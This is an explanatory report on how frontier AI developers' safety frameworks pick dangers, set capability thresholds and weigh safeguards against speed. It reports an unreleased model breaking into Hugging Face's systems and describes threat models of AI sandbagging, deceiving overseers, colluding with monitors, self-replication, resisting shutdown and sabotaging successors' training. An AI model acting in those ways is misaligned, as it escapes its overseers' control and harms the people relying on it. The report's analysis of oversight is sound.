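# How frontier AI developers identify risks before deployment and weigh them against speed

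## What a frontier safety framework is and when it applies

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do about any it finds. Such dangers include help with building a biological weapon, an attack on well-defended computer networks, or an AI system that works against the people running it. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of general ability are called frontier developers. Three of them published frameworks early, under different names. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

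The companies wrote these documents themselves and adopted them voluntarily, though California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar. A framework applies when a company has to decide whether to proceed with a powerful model. This happens several times, mostly before the public has heard of the model.

### The stages of a model's life

Work on a new model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and code. A large run uses so much computing power that stopping it halfway is expensive, so the natural time for a risk decision is before the run starts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows its methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to limit the burden of that work.

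Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Models run code and use tools during this stage, so they can do damage while still in training. A developer can pause here too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. It had found that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning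 run.

Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model, often to write code or run experiments, and often well before any release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review that precedes internal deployment. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025. The concern was models good enough at machine learning research to speed up AI development.

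After that the developer may choose a limited release, to selected customers or testers, or a general release to anyone who signs up or pays. GPT-6 Astra, the finished version of the model that had worried OpenAI in August, went through both. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. The strongest hacking abilities were to stay with a small group of trusted testers. A model can therefore be in general release while some of its abilities remain in limited release. A developer can also stop before general release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

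The order is looser in practice, because developers go back and train released models further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model can therefore go through the pre-deployment stage repeatedly, and a test result from one version may be a poor guide to the next. The protections also differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) put most weight on sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

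### The basic terms

A developer might worry, for example, that a person with an ordinary science degree could use its AI model to make and spread a known pathogen. A threat model describes who could do such harm, by which steps, and how bad it would be. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the AI model would give such a person significant help. The framework calls for stronger protection at that level.

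Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. In some, testers compare the model's answers to a set of questions with experts' answers. Others, called uplift trials, measure how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. Developers learn little from these evaluations unless testers make a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities, which the field calls elicitation. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

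Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, automatically filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who gets access, and securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called residual risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to assessing residual risk separately for each threat model.

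A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be released. The threshold concerns what the model can do, whereas the release decision concerns the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Good safeguards can in principle reduce that risk to an acceptable level, however capable the model is. The clearest example is Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days after announcing, in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), that it was the first model to reach the highest level for hacking ability in the company's framework. Whether the safeguards justified the release is a separate question.

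Developers publish the results in several forms. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. The report must also cover an unreleased model if staff already use it and its risks from misalignment or automated research could far exceed those in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. The most demanding form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind already uses the term for its reviews, while OpenAI treats safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation as a goal.

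### The if-then commitment

A conditional promise ties these terms together. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2026) described this as the principle behind its first policy, written in September 2023. Language models were essentially chat programs then, and the company wanted a way to make commitments about dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly.

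In the original scheme, each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more capable models. Anthropic described these two in detail and left ASL-4 and beyond mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the scheme as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same approach to the whole industry, with thresholds set in advance, specific safeguards attached to each, and readiness to pause if the safeguards are missing.

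Part of the appeal of a framework is that a company sets its conditions before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it. Anthropic says this worked at the first serious threshold, ASL-3. The need to meet that standard pushed its staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and the company turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the filters are real and some competitors have since built similar ones.

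Judging whether the "if" half of the promise had been met turned out to be harder than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. In these cases the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That seems the right response to an unclear test, but it means the safeguards depend less on the condition than the original design suggested.

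The "then" half has changed as well. Since version 3.0 of its framework (February 2026), Anthropic has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has made its promise to hold back conditional. OpenAI's framework is now arguably closer to the 2023 idea. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

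### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI (2025) dates its first framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind followed with a broadly similar one. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

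METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), the most recent count though now a year old, lists twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The policies differ more than their shared label implies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, which matters because weak testing makes it easy for a model to stay under any threshold. METR based its entry for Anthropic on version 2.2 of the RSP, which is no longer in force.

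The three frameworks stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Framework | Current version | Basic units |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | Capability thresholds, each with company plans and industry recommendations; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals; Risk Reports |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | 2, published April 15, 2025 | Tracked Categories of ability; High and Critical thresholds; Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |
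| Flynn and colleagues: Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, published April 17, 2026 | Critical Capability Levels; Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks; safety case reviews |

Anthropic revises its framework most often, with five versions of the RSP issued between February and July 2026. Its policy page, last updated on December 2, still listed 3.4 as the newest. OpenAI's entry is most likely to go out of date, because the company announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of that framework dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Six weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices, and no replacement appears to have come out since. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show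 how its practices line up with new legal requirements, but it described the Preparedness Framework there as still the foundation. OpenAI therefore judged Astra, its most dangerous model to date, under a framework it had already decided to replace.

### What the frameworks leave out

All three frameworks cover only severe harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, treats some users unfairly or helps with petty fraud can hurt many people, but companies handle these problems through usage rules, ordinary product testing and research on social effects. Anthropic states this division explicitly in the RSP and adds that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important. Passing a framework's assessment is therefore no evidence that a product is safe in everyday use.

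Developers include different risks in their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to other policies, including its limits on using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. Cohere, a smaller developer, includes illegal discrimination and insecure code, risks that the three larger companies would treat as product matters.

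### What testing and safeguards cost

Every step in a framework takes time, staff or computing power that the company could use to build its next model. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late because its testers were still improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had rushed the testers and made the evaluations worse.

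Safeguards also take computing power to run. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin estimated that it requires roughly 20% extra computing. No such monitoring was running during the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. After the break-in, the company made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

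Delaying or restricting a model also hurts users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security holes. The possible losses in medicine and science are larger and harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a former biologist, entered AI hoping it would speed up the treatment of major diseases. Amodei (2026) nonetheless argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a gamble with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong.

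A company that delays a release can lose revenue and fall behind competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities, and gives this as a reason for setting itself public goals. It also commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In both cases, people inside the company make the judgement, and the company bears much of the loss from a delay.

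## Choosing which dangers to look for

A developer cannot test a model for everything that might go wrong, so its staff first have to choose a handful of dangers to look for. A danger missing from the list has no threshold, which means no test result can trigger the safeguards that the developer's framework promises. OpenAI publishes the criteria it uses to choose, Google DeepMind describes a broad search that ends in expert judgement, and Anthropic commits to explaining its choices in each Risk Report.

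### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

Legal definitions set much lower thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people with a model's help would count under that document but probably not under the Preparedness Framework.

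Anthropic has a similar split. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figures. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework that uses the 50-death figure, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, separates severe harm from merely "significant" harm but puts no number on either.

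| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems; no figures |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, and "significant" harm at a lower level; no figures |

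The figures describe events that have not happened, so staff still have to judge whether a chain of events starting with a model could plausibly end in thousands of deaths.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gathers candidate dangers from its own research and, where it thinks appropriate, from academics, specialists, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. An ability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

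1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the level of severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using tools from before frontier AI (those of 2021, for instance).
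5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, the severe harm follows at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The last criterion suits a procedure that runs before release, because a sudden harm leaves no time to learn from experience. If a harm builds slowly, a company may be able to notice it after release and respond.

OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors). It tests for them in each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance.

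OpenAI can put dangers that fall short of the criteria into a second group, the Research Categories. Some of these need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked danger. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these dangers, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists a possible response to each.

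| Research Category | The ability in question | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, with no person directing it | A report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend), if the model is at High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in a safety test than in real use | Tests that overcome the problem, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
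| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gaining resources | Making it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models, sabotaging protections | Safeguards that hold up despite the ability, if the model is at High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone develop or obtain such a weapon | Stronger safeguards, worked out with the US government |

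OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked group in April 2025, despite their severity, because much of the relevant expertise is classified and the company cannot fully study the danger on its own. It also pointed to physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material. In the same revision, it split an older category, Model Autonomy, into three. It tracked self-improvement but left long-range autonomy and replication for research because it considered their threat models not yet mature enough. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that these were the first changes since OpenAI unveiled the framework, so the original list had been in place for sixteen months.

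### How Google and Anthropic choose

Google starts with a wider search, in which its staff consider what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it has. They also draw on internal lists of risks, in-house experts and outside research, then decide which risks could be significant or severe. Google chose four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain of machine learning research and misalignment. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute observed that the previous version of Google's framework credited the selection to "early research" without describing a formal method. The current version, 3.1, describes the inputs in more detail but still gives no rule for choosing among the candidate risks.

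Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. They sit below the main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses a similar term, Tracked Categories, for its gravest dangers. Google has defined two Tracked Capability Levels so far. One covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to learn about the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google assesses the residual risk at both tracked and critical levels, but it requires a safety case only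 at critical levels.

Anthropic leaves more of the choice to its Risk Reports. Each report must state the criteria the company used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess, a step the Anthropic policy calls threat model identification. The report must then describe the threat models themselves, which the policy calls specification. At a minimum these cover four:

- people with basic technical training making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
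- well-resourced teams developing new ones;
- misaligned AI systems committing sabotage in high-stakes settings;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields.

Each report gives readers a new explanation, but the criteria could change from one report to the next. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, stay the same until it revises its framework.

Anthropic's minimum list omits hacking, which the other two companies treat as a main danger. Anthropic's models are capable of it. The Future of Life Institute reported that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them. Anthropic's strict definition of catastrophe may explain the omission, though Anthropic gives no reason in its policy. The company can add cyberattacks to any Risk Report, and it restricts its models' hacking abilities by other means.

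### Harmful manipulation as a test case

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it said persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It did not publish its judgment on each criterion, but the definitions are specific enough to apply to a hypothetical case. One such case would be a small group using a model to hold millions of persuasive conversations to swing an election or turn people against a vaccine during an epidemic.

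The danger is plausible, since it is easy to describe how a conversation could change someone's behaviour. It is probably also net new. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 a small group could not have held millions of individual conversations cheaply. Severity varies by case. Vaccine refusal could cause thousands of deaths, while the harm from a swung election would depend on what the winners did afterwards.

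Manipulation does worse on measurability. Testers can measure whether volunteers change their minds after talking to a model, but OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and much else has to happen before a changed opinion leads to a death. Manipulation does worst on the last criterion, because opinions usually shift over weeks or months, which gives journalists, health officials and online platforms time to respond. But an election result would be harder to undo, so even here the answer is not clear-cut.

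In its own explanation, OpenAI stressed the definition of severe harm and argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

Google agrees with much of this. It calls research on severe manipulation nascent and labels its threshold exploratory. It also accepts that the harm would come more slowly and that social defences are possible. But Google keeps the danger on its list, and treats those points as reasons to avoid very costly security for the model's weights. It lists a danger if large-scale harm could reasonably result, even if the harm would be gradual or the tests for it are poor.

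OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is also one of four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always treat as systemic. However, OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation, and it considers monitoring after release better than pre-release testing for many such risks. Google has a risk level to test a new model against before its first general release, while OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring how people use the model afterwards. OpenAI's approach is defensible for an organised influence campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts, but it would work less well if the damage came before anyone recognised the pattern.

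### Building a threat model

Once a danger is on the list, staff have to describe it precisely enough to test for, starting with who might cause it. In OpenAI's main biological threat model, this is a novice with a basic technical background. In Anthropic's threat model for new weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The choice determines what counts as dangerous help, because a well-funded team may lack only one of the many things a novice lacks.

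Developers next break the harmful project into steps. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release, and its tests cover all five. Developers then look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most such actors today. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic identifies the bottleneck as scarce expertise, which perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have.

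The next question is what the model would change. Anthropic asks whether the team could use the model to finish work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists. This comparison needs a baseline, and the companies use different ones. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares it with the best AI of 2023, and Google assumes no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline helps a company notice gradual increases in danger. If it compared each new model with last month's, every release would seem to add very little, even as the danger grew.

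Finally, staff estimate the scale of the harm. Anthropic has in mind events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Testers use these parts together to decide what to look for. A high score on general biology questions would not be conclusive, because the concern is whether the model can replace a particular kind of expert. Google says it takes a similar last step, defining a critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm.

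The method also works when the actor is the AI itself. In Anthropic's sabotage threat model, a misaligned system used widely inside an AI company might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. The system would need extensive access and some ability to deceive, and it could generally do lasting damage only if nobody noticed. A developer can therefore limit a model's access and test whether it can hide its actions.

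Outsiders can only partly check this reasoning. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained neither full lists of scenarios nor complete risk models. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to overcome each obstacle would help an attacker. But as a result, a company's own experts usually decide whether a threat model is realistic. At OpenAI, approval comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders.

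### Looking for dangers nobody has listed

A threat model covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. Developers have several ways to search for others, but most work better for finding new forms of a known problem.

In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a model without a fixed list of questions. The EU code calls for this kind of testing to find unexpected behaviour and abilities. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers before launching GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, which helps because people from one company tend to try the same things. They also had access to versions of the model over several months, which is harder to arrange when a developer releases improved models every few weeks or months.

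Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, draw on a larger group of people. Anthropic uses them mainly to find jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These reports show where protection against a listed danger is weak, but they would reveal a new category of danger only by luck.

Developers can learn about dangers from reports of misuse by real users. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through automated monitoring, warnings from staff, user complaints, regulators, the press, and activity on and off its services. Such evidence is useful for catching harms that start small and grow, but it could come too late for a danger that meets OpenAI's fifth criterion.

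Companies also consult experts. For its earlier policy, Anthropic commissioned research and spoke to specialists, forecasters and other developers. Meta holds workshops where outside experts may propose new catastrophic outcomes, then designs tests for any it adopts. OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The council should improve OpenAI's understanding of hacking, but it is less likely to identify a danger outside its field.

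Forecasting gives some warning before a model exists. Meta compares a planned model with a reference class of similar ones to anticipate its risks, and OpenAI uses forecasts to decide whether a model needs assessment partway through development. Such forecasts depend on the new model resembling earlier ones, which is least likely when an unfamiliar ability appears.

Incidents are the most convincing evidence of danger and the most damaging to obtain. After an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," as Constantin recounted. Yet OpenAI had anticipated much of this danger in the 2025 version of its framework, warning that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. It misjudged how close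 the danger was, so better measurement might have prevented the break-in, though better brainstorming probably would not have.

The November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found little in the way of formal procedures for unknown risks:

- Anthropic's policy specified no measures for finding new kinds of danger before deployment, although its red-teaming and bug bounties could help.
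- OpenAI's entry cited adversarial testing, red-teaming and bug bounties across its corporate, research and product systems. This comes from the part of the framework on security controls, so it concerns holes in the company's systems more than new dangers from its models.
- Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other domains might pose severe risks.
- Meta had the clearest process, with its expert workshops and new tests.
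- xAI had no designated process, though it emphasised realistic test environments.
- DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework to examine.

The summer 2026 index, with evidence up to June 3, shows modest change. The Future of Life Institute still found no pre-deployment measures for new risk domains in Anthropic's documents, but added that the company's process includes literature reviews, expert consultation, alignment research and lessons from monitoring and incidents. The two later revisions of the RSP list no new procedure of this kind. OpenAI's entry was unchanged, and Google DeepMind's promise now covered significant as well as severe risks. Meta had added threat modelling in advance for models with new abilities.

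*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### The trouble with requiring measurement

OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable may exclude the dangers people understand least, because those are the hardest to measure. A model is no less dangerous because researchers haven't yet developed good tests for the harm it could do.

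Meta's criteria, which helped inspire OpenAI's, require a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. They don't list measurability as a separate condition, but they still partly require it, because Meta counts a risk as plausible only if its staff can define a scenario that they can simulate.

OpenAI also seems to apply its rule unevenly. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because that could bring a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI abilities. But the path from faster research to thousands of deaths is at least as indirect as the one from mass manipulation. There may be good reasons to treat self-improvement as more serious, but reaching that ranking from the five criteria takes a good deal of judgement.

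The argument for the rule is that a promise to act at a dangerous level means little if nobody can tell whether a model has reached that level. Staff under pressure to release the model could interpret the promise as they liked. OpenAI addresses the excluded dangers through its Research Categories, which it presented as a way to keep up with emerging abilities. These categories have some practical effect, because a model that can deceive its overseers may need stronger safeguards if it has also reached a threshold in a tracked area.

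That reply is only partly convincing. A Research Category has no High or Critical level, so even an alarming result there does not by itself require OpenAI to hold a model back. There is also no deadline for turning a Research Category into a Tracked Category. All five were still Research Categories in early December 2026, twenty months after OpenAI created them. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it gave Astra that rating.

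Google's level for stealth and situational awareness suggests a better way to handle a poorly understood danger. It applies when the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control, so weak tests lead to more caution. A company that takes this approach may spend time and money guarding against something its model cannot do. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction since the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with monitoring, containment and evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Monitoring for unauthorised access or destructive actions can catch a model doing something harmful even if nobody had listed that danger beforehand.

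## Setting the capability level that triggers action

Once a company has decided to watch for a danger, such as a model helping with biological weapons, it has to choose how much help a model must be able to give before the company acts. That level has to be low enough that staff have time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, and high enough that harmless models don't keep triggering it, because a company that pays for heavy protection it doesn't need will soon want to weaken that protection. The level should also be worded clearly enough that two competent people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has reached it.

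Companies have set the level both too low and too high. Anthropic originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify them, and it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. OpenAI's highest level for hacking looked too distant to some readers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, said that level sounded "extremely high". Astra reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published the wording.

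### The current wordings

The table shortens each company's wording but keeps the terms that decide whether a model qualifies.

| Danger | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic | Google: Critical Capability Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons; a separate threshold covers replacing the scarce experts needed for new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
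| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automation | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; a separate level covers automating any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

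For known biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds around helping almost the same kind of person, someone with basic technical training. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave it unclear how much help counts. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or enabling all of them. If a million people had the relevant training, that could be a hundred people or the full million.

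Google writes its threshold in terms of "expected harm" and avoids the word "novice". Expected harm combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. To apply the threshold, Google's staff therefore have to consider how many people might try to build a weapon and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's assessment of its September 2026 model shows. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of that model, concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic had revised in May to match its threat model more closely.

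Anthropic's gap on cyberattacks is old. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier rewrite, noted that the company had said cyber operations "require significant investigation".

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, such as hacking abilities that make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. It uses Critical for abilities that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as the ability to hack in ways that defenders have never seen.

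OpenAI confirmed in September that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is the ability to find flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits, without human help. The model must be able to do this at all severity levels and in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. The second is the ability to devise a new strategy for a complete attack on a well-defended target and carry it out, given only a broad goal. A model could therefore reach Critical by being exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, even if it were poor at planning a long campaign.

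OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how new a strategy has to be, so the wording is still open to dispute. The High level depends on automation, but according to the critique, AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

OpenAI's response to High depends on the danger:

- For biological and chemical weapons, it requires strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model.
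- For hacking, it requires both of these, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company.
- For AI self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

In all three areas, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the necessary protections in a separate announcement and judged that Astra's were sufficient. After its two-week training pause, the company had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is unclear whether an announcement can supply the missing standard, because the framework has no rule on where or how OpenAI must specify it.

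Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated AI research. It also requires a safety case before external deployment. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections for known weapons and to extend those protections to more uses for new weapons. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development work, and AI systems would check the logs for threats.

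### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Companies worry about automated AI research because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help even more, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress could then become too fast for people to test and protect the models. Anthropic has the most detailed definition of when this process would begin, and its threshold can be met in two ways.

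Anthropic's models would meet the threshold by the replacement route if they could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. AI that cost four times as much as the staff would therefore count, but it probably would not meet Google's automation level, which requires roughly comparable costs.

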